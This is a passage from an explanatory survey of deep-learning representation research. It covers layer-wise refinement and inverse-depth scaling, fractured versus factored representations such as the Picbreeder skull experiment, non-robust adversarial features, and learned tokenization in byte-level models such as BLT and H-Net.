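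They tested the equation on a 50-layer network with 5,000 images. The average error was close to zero in three of the four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. This is fairly weak support, because batch normalization, a standard rescaling step in these networks, may keep the average correction near zero anyway. A visualization they reproduce is stronger evidence. In the first block of one stage, the nine image patches that most strongly activated a particular filter showed three light sources and six shiny reflections. In later blocks, eight of the nine were reflections. The filter had become more selective for the same feature rather than detecting a more abstract one.

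Greff and colleagues kept the idea of a hierarchy, but they argued that a network has one level of representation per stage, no matter how many blocks each stage contains.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, described refinement in terms of the loss, another name for the error that training reduces. If a block adds a small correction F(h) to its input h, the loss changes approximately as follows:

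loss(h + F(h)) ≈ loss(h) + F(h) · ∂loss/∂h

The loss falls if F(h) points against the gradient. Training therefore pushes each block toward something like a step of gradient descent on the activations instead of the weights. In four residual networks, the blocks' outputs pointed against the gradient on average, most clearly in the later blocks. Those blocks changed the representation little, and many of the images whose classification they corrected had been just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

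In two of the networks, the first few blocks behaved very differently from the later ones. They changed the representation by up to twice its own size, and deleting them ruined performance. The other two networks had extra convolutional layers between stages, which apparently made these large changes instead. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that residual networks both learn new representations and refine existing ones, and that most of the new ones appear early.

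### Three ways to use depth

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) studied the question in language models. They distinguished three regimes, each of which should produce a different pattern. In the table, ℓ is the number of layers, and an update is the change one layer makes to a token's vector in the residual stream.

| Regime | What layers do | Signature in the activations | Loss due to limited depth |
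|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | Build more abstract features from simpler ones | Simple inputs stop changing early; deeper models keep the early layers of shallower ones and add new levels | Depends on the data |
| Procedural assembly | Take small steps along one smooth path | Updates shrink as depth grows; neighbouring updates point in similar directions | About 1/ℓ³ after full training |
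| Ensemble averaging | Each make a rough estimate of the whole transformation, with errors that partly cancel | Updates shrink as depth grows; neighbouring updates are nearly unrelated | About 1/ℓ |

The last column follows from how errors add up. In ensemble averaging, each layer contributes an error of about 1/ℓ. Independent errors partly cancel, so ℓ of them add up to about √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it scales as 1/ℓ. In procedural assembly, each layer replaces a short piece of a curve with a straight step, which causes an error of about 1/ℓ². The total error is then about √ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ^(3/2), so the loss scales as 1/ℓ³.

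### Evidence from language models

Liu and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410m, a model with 24 layers, and measured how far each layer turned each token's vector. The first and last layers turned it by almost 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers in between each turned it by a similar angle, roughly 26 degrees. For the other 0.4%, the vector stopped changing early. The tokens they checked in this group were the first tokens of documents, rather than especially simple tokens.

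In Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers shrank roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ, and neighbouring updates were nearly uncorrelated. Results were broadly similar in the Qwen-2.5 and OPT model families. Liu and colleagues conclude that compositional assembly does not describe most layers, and that the weak correlation is evidence against a smooth path.

But small, even updates can also come from a hierarchical computation. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports that transformers of different depths, trained on artificial hierarchical data, spread the same computation over however many layers they had, provided they had a minimum number. A deeper model of this kind would make smaller updates, and its tenth layer would not match the tenth layer of a shallower model, even though both were working through the same levels. Averaging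 is also not the only explanation for weakly correlated updates, since layers that each computed a different new feature could produce them too.

The loss provides a separate test. Liu and colleagues assumed that it is a sum of four terms:

loss = c_m/m^α_m + c_ℓ/ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D/D^α_D + L_0

Here m is the model's width, D is the number of training tokens, and L_0 is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. The c's and α's are constants to estimate. The data came from the 2022 Chinchilla study, whose researchers trained more than 400 models with 70 million to just over 16 billion parameters, according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024). Liu and colleagues fitted 203 data points and obtained a depth exponent α_ℓ of 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when they left the first and last layers out of the count. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) used 235 points from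 the same study and obtained 0.97 ± 0.20. All three estimates are compatible with 1 and far from 3.

With the exponent fixed at 1, Liu and Gore estimate c_ℓ at 2.98. If width and training data stay the same, extra layers then have this effect:

| Layers | Loss due to limited depth (2.98/ℓ) | Gain from the last 40 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.075 | – |
| 80 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 120 | 0.025 | 0.012 |

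Going from 40 to 80 layers halves the depth term, and adding another 40 reduces it by only a third as much. Because the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, the first step raises the geometric mean of that probability by about 3.8%, and the second by about 1.2%. The exact figures are uncertain. With an exponent of 0.9, doubling the depth would remove 46% of the depth term, and with 1.5 it would remove 65%. For the Pythia models, Liu and Gore estimate a c_ℓ of 7.26, which would more than double the amounts in the table.

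A power law in the loss does not prove that layers are averaging. Liu and Gore acknowledge that the mainstream explanation of such laws is that some features or skills in the data are common, many are rare, and models learn the common ones first. If so, a larger model improves by learning rarer features, not by averaging out errors.

### The teacher-student experiment

Liu and colleagues trained small, attention-free residual networks to see what procedural assembly and ensemble averaging look like when the task is known. A "teacher" network with 128 blocks and random weights turned random inputs into output probabilities, and "student" networks with 6 to 48 blocks learned to reproduce those probabilities. In one version, all the teacher's blocks had the same weights, so its activations followed a smooth path that a student could imitate in fewer, larger steps. In the other, every block had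 its own random weights, so the activations moved like a random walk and there was no smooth path to imitate.

When the teacher's blocks differed, the students' loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ. Their updates were even, shrank with depth and were nearly uncorrelated, as in Pythia. When the teacher's blocks were identical, the exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3, as the theory of procedural assembly predicts. Liu and colleagues also gave the students a kind of block that follows smooth curves more accurately. This raised the exponent to about 4 when the teacher's blocks were identical and made no difference when they differed. Language models resemble the students whose teacher had differing blocks, so Liu and colleagues consider ensemble averaging the likely explanation.

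When the smooth teacher put nearly all its probability on a few outputs, however, the students trained very slowly and the exponent stayed near 1. Language models often make such peaked predictions, so incomplete training could also produce a 1/ℓ law. Liu and colleagues discount this explanation because they are interested in the loss that remains after training converges. The experiment also had no teacher with a hierarchy of parts, like the one in the Random Hierarchy Model, so it does not show what compositional assembly would look like in the same measurements.

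Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, suggest why layers might end up averaging. Attention uses a non-linear function, softmax, that can put almost all the weight on a few tokens, so every layer can find the relevant tokens directly. In their toy task, a model had to average the labels of the two tokens most similar to a test token. For a model with L layers, the loss splits exactly into two parts:

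loss = C + (A − C)/L

C is the error the layers share, and A − C measures how much their errors differ. Extra layers reduce only the part that differs. When Peng and colleagues used attention without softmax, the loss stopped falling after one or two layers. But every layer in the main model reads the same unchanged context, and the output is the average of the layers' predictions, so the design guarantees averaging. Variants closer to a standard transformer showed similar signs, though Peng and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not operate in full language models.

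### What an average can hide

Liu and colleagues allow for a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers perform different functions and averaging happens within each group. Their example uses Pythia-12b and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". They added noise to the vectors for the landmark's name, which made the model fail, and then restored one activation vector at a time. Restoring a vector at the name helped in an earlier group of layers, and restoring one at "downtown" helped in a later group. The model apparently recalled facts about the Space Needle first and then picked out the city, with each step spread over many layers. This resembles Greff and colleagues' stages, but the evidence comes from a single prompt, which the smaller Pythia models could not complete even without the noise.

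The averaging account also doesn't cover the first and last layers, which make large changes whatever the model's depth. The evidence comes from small, old models. The Chinchilla runs went up to about 16 billion parameters and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion, both a small fraction of the size of DeepSeek-V3.

Averages over tokens can also hide rare computations that need many steps in sequence. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on such a computation, and that extra layers lower the loss on that token by 5, a very large improvement. The average loss would fall by only 0.005, less than a seventh of the gain from doubling the layers from 40 to 80 in the table above. The angles can also miss these computations, because they measure how far a layer moves a vector and not what the movement accomplishes. Experiments that skip layers or pose multi-step problems, some of them in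 larger models, test for such computations more directly.

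## The view that good performance hides poor representations

Some researchers argue that a network's accuracy does not show that its representation is good. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) use the term "representational optimism" for the hope that good representations develop on their own as networks and training data grow. They argue that two networks can produce identical outputs while one has an orderly representation and the other a jumbled one, and that ordinary training tends to produce the jumbled kind.

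### Fractured and entangled representations

The fractured entangled representation hypothesis describes two faults. A representation is fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. A language model with one mechanism for adding in physics problems and another for adding in calculus would have a fractured representation of addition, and improving the first mechanism would not improve the second. A representation is entangled if things that ought to vary independently affect each other. In an image generator, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

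The opposite ideal is a unified factored representation. It is unified because the network reuses a single mechanism for each concept wherever that concept applies, and factored because independent concepts stay separate. Kumar and colleagues compare this kind of representation to modular software, and the fractured kind to spaghetti code full of copied fragments. Both programs may pass the same tests, but the spaghetti code is much harder to extend. They expect fractured networks to do worst where training examples are sparse, because a rule learned in one context won't carry over to another.

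### One skull, two networks

To test the idea, Kumar and colleagues needed two networks that behaved the same but had different histories. They found the first on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing every pixel's hue, saturation and brightness from its x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated and combined the parents' networks to make the next generation, occasionally adding neurons or connections. Nobody had to set a target, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

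These networks are unusually easy to inspect. The picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can also draw each hidden neuron as a picture by colouring each pixel according to the neuron's activation there.

Kumar and colleagues first rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then gave a second network the same architecture and random weights. After 100,000 steps of gradient descent, training it to match the skull at all 65,536 pixels, it produced a skull that looks the same as the original.

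The neurons in the two networks differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. That network contains only 24 distinct neuron pictures. In the trained network, Kumar and colleagues found no symmetric encoding of the skull in any of the 12 layers before the output. Those layers hold fine, irregular patterns that combine into a symmetric skull only at the output.

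Some neurons in these networks apply a Gaussian, a bell-shaped function that has the same value at x and −x. A neuron that computes a Gaussian of x therefore has the same output at mirrored points in the left and right halves of the picture, and so does every later neuron that depends only on it. The trained network could use the same functions, but it learned the two halves separately.

Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture at each value. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull and nearly always broke its symmetry. The paper shows only selected examples, but the researchers tried to show both networks at their best and released the complete set. Networks that drew a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. In the evolved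 apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side without changing anything else.

A representation could be orderly but look disorderly neuron by neuron, because a feature may lie along a direction that combines many neurons. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions along which each layer's activations varied most, and drew those directions as pictures. The pictures were slightly more orderly than those of individual neurons but far less orderly than the evolved network's. The researchers also changed the weights along random directions, which is equivalent to rotating a layer's axes at random and then varying a single weight. The evolved skull still changed in recognizable ways, and the trained one still fell apart. These results make a hidden set of orderly axes unlikely, but both checks assume that the axes are perpendicular,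 so neither tests for the overlapping directions of superposition.

The larger problem is that the two networks developed under different pressures. People had steered the evolved one for many generations. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps of its ancestry, then a face, and the skull inherited both. The trained network had only one finished picture to copy. Its training data included every pixel, so there were no unseen inputs on which a better representation could have helped. The experiment proves that networks with identical behaviour can have very different representations, but not that gradient descent produces the worse kind when a network has to generalize.

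Kumar and colleagues blame gradient descent only in part. They cite a 2011 experiment in which the evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without human guidance. The networks it found were much more bloated than the originals, which suggests that pursuing one fixed target is part of the problem.

Gradient descent can also produce better representations of these same pictures. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons whose pictures nearly duplicated another neuron's in the same layer, and retrained the rest. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left neurons whose pictures had much clearer symmetry. To score the networks, they nudged each remaining weight and used a vision-language model to check whether the output still showed the original subject, such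 as a skull. Their method always scored above zero, while three standard ways of pruning a network to the same size scored zero. The score peaked at a different depth for each picture and fell quickly with more or fewer layers.

Do and colleagues also trained one network on three pictures at once, and the orderly features disappeared. Kumar and colleagues had wondered whether a network trained on many skulls would eventually learn that skulls are symmetric. The three pictures were unrelated and had less in common than three skulls would, so this experiment leaves that question open.

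### From pictures to language models

Kumar and colleagues treat the skull as a metaphor for a language model, with pixels standing for prompts and colours for answers. Their evidence for this comparison is weak. The best-known example involves GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In all three trials of each question, it correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. They conclude that GPT-3 used different mechanisms for different objects. The example is out of date, because GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Even for GPT-3, a wrong total isn't enough to identify the mechanism behind it, since a single procedure for adding could have received a wrong number from the part of the model that processed the sentence.

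Kumar and colleagues reply that a newer model may have covered the gaps without unifying anything, just as the network trained to draw the skull produces a perfect image. That is possible, but behaviour alone cannot settle the question if errors count as evidence of fracture and correct answers don't count against it. Later studies have therefore looked for fracture and entanglement in more controlled ways.

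Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested the "factored" half of the ideal on artificial data. They ran five hidden random processes side by side. At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations had its own token. A small transformer learned to predict the next token, with no indication that each token stood for five symbols.

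To predict well, the model has to track the state of all five processes, and two numbers are enough to describe what is known about each. A factored representation, which tracks the processes separately, needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a joint representation, which tracks every combination of their states, needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's activations. A joint representation would have needed 135 to account for the same share. The model represented the processes in nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream. A wider model with ample room for a joint representation gave similar results.

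Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are noise, and this shared uncertainty links the processes, so tracking them separately now loses information. The transformers still used about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavier noise, they later expanded into more dimensions, which improved their predictions.

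Shai and colleagues call this a reason for representational optimism. The experiment is good evidence that gradient descent does not always entangle independent things, and that it can even favour separating them when doing so lowers accuracy. But counting dimensions cannot show whether a network stores the same rule several times, so the experiment provides little evidence about fracture. The researchers also took their data from processes they had built to be separable, and real text may be less so.

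Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, came closer to testing fracture in a real language model. They queried 230 facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements, at 105 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. If all formats drew on one store of facts, a fact that the model could retrieve in one format should also be available in any other format it could handle. This prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases. However, the criterion for handling a format was lenient, requiring reliable answers on only a quarter of the facts.

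A second analysis did not depend on that criterion. It split the log-probability of the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, into parts:

log-probability = average + fact effect + task effect + interaction + noise

With a single store, some facts would be easier than others and some formats easier than others, but the interaction would be zero. In the final model, the variation divided as follows:

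| Source of variation | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Some facts are easier in every format | 35% |
| Task | Some formats are easier for every fact | 3% |
| Interaction | Particular facts are easier in particular formats | 23% |
| Noise | The same question in different words gets different results | 39% |

The interaction makes up more than a third of what remains after excluding noise. It was only 4% early in training, so further training did not remove it. The fact effect is larger, which suggests that the formats also share a good deal.

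Elhelo and colleagues also searched several OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models for small sets of neurons and attention heads (the units that work in parallel within an attention layer) that mattered for one fact in one format. For countries' official languages in a 7-billion-parameter model, silencing such a set lowered accuracy on its target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and changed other results by at most 8%. However, because the search penalized any set that affected other formats, it could find parts specific to one format but would have missed any shared parts that existed alongside them.

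This kind of fracture may matter less when a model reasons before it answers. Elhelo and colleagues silenced the parts for a format in one Gemma model. Accuracy fell by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it first wrote out its reasoning. Silencing the parts for a different format hurt answers with reasoning more than direct ones. The model apparently reaches the same fact by several routes when it reasons.

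### Training for more regular activations

If fractured representations do harm, then training a network to have more orderly ones should help it generalize. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, put this to the test. Their group includes two of the researchers behind the skull experiment. They train the main network alongside an autoencoder, a second network that squeezes the first one's activations through a very narrow layer and tries to reconstruct them. They call it a Unified Factored Organizer, or UFO. The main network minimizes

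loss = task loss + λ · reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the second term. Regular patterns are easier to reconstruct, so the main network has a reason to make its activations regular. It cannot cheat by making them tiny, because the method rescales them first. The autoencoder learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best. If it learned from all of them, it would adapt to the irregular ones and relieve the main network of the pressure to change.

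On the Picbreeder butterfly, this method produced neurons with clearer symmetry than ordinary training did. The improvement varied with the random starting weights, and the butterfly's small body was slightly less accurate.

Sheppard and colleagues then tested performance on unseen problems. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which whole numbers wrap around after 96. Networks often memorize the training half of such a task quickly but start to solve the other half only much later, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the median run needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half. Adding a UFO cut this to between 8,000 and 48,000 steps, depending on the version. Without weight decay, the fastest version needed 11,000 steps instead of 1.255 million. But two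 of its eight runs never reached 99%, and another version succeeded in only one run of eight.

This is the best evidence so far that more regular activations help a network generalize. But part of the gain may come simply from compressing the activations, since an autoencoder whose random weights were never trained still made training 2.4 to 3 times as fast in two of the four versions. Modular division also has one compact rule that covers every case, unlike most of what a language model learns.

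Sheppard and colleagues have not applied the method to large language models, and they call the evidence about those models contradictory. Researchers have found smooth, regular patterns in the activations for counting, colours and days of the week, but harmless changes to a prompt lower GPT-5's performance at following instructions. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have unified representations of topics that are common in the training data and fractured representations of rare ones.

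### Useful features that people cannot see

The work on fracture concerns how a network organizes what it has learned, while an older argument concerns which properties of the input it has learned to use. These can vary independently. The trained skull network reproduces the picture exactly, but its internal organization is disorderly. Another network could have one tidy mechanism for each feature and still rely on features that no person would notice.

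The argument about content began with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network get them wrong. Many researchers regarded them as malfunctions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these examples arise because networks use real patterns in the data that people cannot see.

For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

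E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E is the average over images. The feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an adversary has made the most damaging change allowed:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here δ is any change to the pixels below a fixed size, usually too small for a person to notice. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Suppose ear shape and a faint pixel pattern both separate dogs from cats with an average agreement of 0.5. If the adversary can shift the ear feature by at most 0.1 and the pixel pattern by 2, the ear feature's agreement stays at 0.4 or more, while the pattern's drops to −1.5, so the pattern strongly indicates the wrong class. Nothing in ordinary training favors ear shape, because both features reduce the error on unaltered photographs.

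To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues carried out this experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random and altered the pixels slightly until the classifier assigned the photograph to that class.
3. They relabelled the photograph with the new class. To a person, the resulting data set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships as frogs.
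4. They trained a new network on this data set alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the new network classified about 63% of the test photographs correctly, compared with about 95% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Because the new labels were chosen at random, a photograph's visible content gave no clue to its label. Anything the network learned about cats must therefore have come from the tiny alterations, and it also helped the network recognize cats in ordinary photographs.

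In a second version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label. If every altered dog image carries the next label on the list, a network that relies on visible content will give unaltered dogs that label too and fail the test. The network trained on these images still classified about 44% of the test images correctly.

The main reply to Ilyas and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), argues that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, networks should be able to learn good representations from them under other training methods too. It reports that these features were of little use for methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, and concludes that they resemble shortcuts tied to one way of training. This weakens the idea that networks have discovered a hidden but equally good description of the visual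 world, though it doesn't refute the original result, because the features did predict the labels of new photographs.

Not all adversarial examples depend on such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. So a network's vulnerability to attack doesn't by itself show that it relies on patterns people can't see.

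The features may also be less alien than they seem. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many of them could respond to small but highly predictive parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker could imitate such a part with a change nobody would notice. The network would then be using some of the same evidence a person uses, but giving far too much weight to a small piece of it.

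## How much is learned from raw data and how much is built in

The first of the five assumptions holds that training finds the features and engineers don't supply them. Nobody now writes an edge detector into an image network or a grammar into a language model, so as a claim about hand-designed features the assumption has aged well. But people still make decisions that gradient descent can't revise:

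- They cut the input into units. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and most image transformers receive a grid of square patches.
- They select the data. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, trained models on bytes instead of tokens, but some of the text came from a collection that engineers had already cleaned and filtered.
- They alter the data. As Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, explain, image networks of the DINO family learn to represent differently altered copies of a photograph alike. Whoever chooses the alterations, such as crops or colour changes, also chooses what the network should ignore.
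- They train in stages. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, spent the first 30% of training on averaged groups of four bytes and only then switched to single bytes.

In a typical language model, then, "end to end" means from tokens to token probabilities.

### How a tokenizer cuts text

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually three. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), most current open models turn bytes into tokens with byte-pair encoding or a similar method. Byte-pair encoding starts with the 256 byte values as its vocabulary. It repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a size the engineers chose.

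Suppose the sample contains "seat" six times, "sea" five times, "tea" four times and "team" three times. The first three merges are:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + a | 18 | ea |
| 2 | s + ea | 11 | sea |
| 3 | t + ea | 7 | tea |

If the engineers stop here, the tokenizer will cut the new word "steam" into "s", "tea" and "m". Steam has nothing to do with tea, but the method only counts how often letters occur together. Real vocabularies are much larger. GPT-2 had about 50,000 tokens, Llama 3 has 128,000 and Gemma 3 has 262,000. A Llama 3 token averages about 4.57 bytes of English, according to *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026).

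The language model receives only a number for each token. In the example, "tea" would be number 258, the third token added after the 256 bytes (which are numbered from 0), and nothing about 258 indicates that the word contains an "a". In a spelling test by Pagnoni and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3's tokenizer spelled words correctly in 1.1% of cases, compared with 99.9% for a model of the same size that worked from bytes. The gap depends on the model and the test. On the benchmark that includes this spelling task, Wang and colleagues report scores between 70% and 81% for their tokenized models and more than 99% for their byte models.

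A tokenizer learns its vocabulary from data, unlike older, hand-designed feature extractors. But as *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) points out, it uses only frequency and does so before the language model is trained, and the model cannot revise the vocabulary. Tokenization therefore conflicts with end-to-end training more than with learning from data.

Engineers accept this because tokens save computation. A text has roughly four times as many bytes as tokens, and the large feed-forward layers that do most of the computation run once per position.

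### Models that learn where to cut

Pagnoni and colleagues replaced tokens with patches, groups of bytes whose length depends on how predictable the text is. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but once that letter is an M, the rest of "Mozart" is easy. A small language model with 100 million parameters estimates the probability p(v) of each possible next byte v, and from these probabilities the system computes an entropy:

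H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

If four bytes are equally likely to come next, the entropy H is 2 bits. If one byte has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, H is about 0.24 bits. A new patch starts where H exceeds a threshold or, in the largest experiment, where H rises by more than a set amount from one byte to the next. A small encoder turns each patch into a vector, a large transformer processes these vectors, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes. The large transformer runs most often where the text is hardest to predict.

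With the same training computation, the 8-billion-parameter byte model averaged 61.1% on seven tests, against 60.0% for a model with Llama 3's tokenizer. However, Pagnoni and colleagues lowered the threshold for starting a new patch at test time, which improved the byte model's scores by letting it take more steps. A version that started a new patch after every space scored 58.0%. The small model that sets the patch boundaries is trained separately, so the system learns where to put them, but it isn't trained end to end.

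H-Net does learn end to end. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, designed it to replace what they call a "handcrafted preprocessing step". An encoder gives each byte a vector that also reflects the bytes before it. A component called the router then compares neighbouring vectors:

p_t = ½ · (1 − cos(q_t, k_(t−1)))

Here q_t and k_(t−1) are learned transformations of the current vector and the previous one, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The value of p_t is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The router starts a new chunk wherever p_t is at least 0.5, which means the angle is at least 90 degrees. Only the vectors at these boundaries go to the main network. A decoder then combines the main network's output with the encoder's byte-level vectors to predict the next byte.

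Yes-or-no boundaries are a problem for gradient descent. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves every boundary where it was, so the gradient gives no indication of which way to move them. H-Net solves this by blending uncertain chunks with earlier ones:

z̄_t = P_t · ẑ_t + (1 − P_t) · z̄_(t−1)

The main network's output for chunk t is ẑ_t, and P_t is the router's value at the start of that chunk. When P_t = 1, the result is ẑ_t alone, and when P_t = 0.5, half of the result comes from earlier chunks. This weighting makes the prediction change smoothly with P_t, so the prediction error can train the router. An extra penalty pushes the average chunk length towards a target, because the network might otherwise keep every byte or discard nearly all of them.

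The main network can itself be an H-Net, which groups chunks into larger chunks. Hwang and colleagues compared several versions with a 1.3-billion-parameter tokenized transformer, using the same data and the same computation per byte. They measured prediction in bits per byte, where lower is better and models with different units can be compared.

| Model | How it forms units | Bits per byte | Average on seven tests |
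|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Byte-pair encoding | 0.730 | 55.5% |
| H-Net, one level | Fixed cuts at spaces and similar characters | 0.726 | 57.1% |
| H-Net, one level | Learned cuts | 0.728 | 56.2% |
| H-Net, two levels | Learned cuts | 0.715 | 58.2% |

Learning where to cut the text at one level worked no better than cutting at spaces, though the version with fixed cuts had more parameters (1.6 billion against 1.3 billion). The learned cuts mostly fell at spaces. Performance clearly improved only with a second level, which sometimes joined words into units like "the backbone" or "such as". None of these models had two levels of fixed cuts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of learning the cuts from the effect of having a second level.

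Learned cuts matter more where spaces don't show where to divide the input. On a Chinese test of identifying what pronouns refer to, the two-level H-Net scored 66.3%, the version with fixed cuts 62.9% and the tokenized transformer 59.9%. On human DNA, models without chunks needed about 3.6 times as much data as one-level H-Nets to reach the same performance. On code, however, learned and fixed cuts performed almost equally well.

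H-Net removes the need for engineers to supply a vocabulary, but they must instead choose the number of levels, the target chunk length and the rule that places boundaries where neighbouring vectors differ. In a smaller set of experiments with matched computation, an ordinary transformer working directly on bytes averaged 44.1%, against 53.3% for a tokenized one. This suggests that a byte model needs a built-in hierarchy to be competitive.

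### Chunks without a built-in hierarchy

Wang and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2026 with byte models that have no separate levels. They had a model with 1 billion parameters copy strings of English words written without spaces. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and the model attended to the same position while copying several letters. It had apparently collected information about each word at these positions.

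They then tested whether the model could work with such chunks alone. In 7 of its 28 layers, all late in the network, they replaced each byte's vector with one average per chunk of about four bytes, without retraining. Performance stayed close to normal. The same change badly damaged a tokenized model in nearly every range of layers.

This is good evidence that a hierarchy of bytes and chunks can develop without an architecture that imposes it, but the comparison favours the byte model in two ways. Averaging four tokens mixes several words together, whereas averaging four bytes often stays within one word. The byte model, unlike the tokenized model, had also spent the first 30% of its training on averages of four neighbouring units, in its case bytes, so it may have learned to handle averages then.

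The byte models predicted text better than tokenized models with the same number of parameters, but worse than tokenized models with the same training computation. When Wang and colleagues had the tokenized models run their layers four times over, most of the byte models' advantage in prediction disappeared. Much of that advantage evidently came from the extra computation that longer sequences require.

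The evaluation method can also reverse such a result. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, a tokenized model scored 0.600 bits per byte on code, clearly better than the byte-level model, when both processed matching stretches of text. When the test used longer stretches than the tokenized model had seen in training, its score worsened to 0.843 and the byte-level model appeared to win.

### Convolution and vision transformers

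In image recognition, the main built-in structure was convolution, which assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image. The Vision Transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), drops most of this structure. It cuts a photograph into patches of 16×16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector and processes the vectors like words in a sentence. A photograph of 224×224 pixels becomes 14 × 14 = 196 patches, and attention can connect any two of them in the first layer.

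The network then has to learn from data what convolution would have provided. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) reports that Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of the same size. After training on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat the best results on several benchmarks. The 2020 paper concludes that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", where inductive bias means the assumptions built into a network's design.

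Some design remains even here. The grid of patches is the same for every photograph and may cut an eye in half, much as a tokenizer would split words if it cut text after every fourth letter. The model image-GPT went further and used single pixels. *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases* (2021) attributes the model's success to its extreme size and depth, which let it learn spatial relationships from scratch. But image-GPT's designers still sorted all colours into 512 groups first.

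### Hinton's GLOM

Two of the three researchers who wrote the 2015 review have since proposed architectures with a hierarchy built in. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021) starts from evidence that people analyse a scene as a tree, in which a face contains a nose and the nose contains a nostril. Every image has a different tree. An ordinary program would create a record in memory for each part and link it to its whole. A neural network can't assign a group of neurons to each part in this way, because a neuron's weights determine what it does and don't change from one image to the next.

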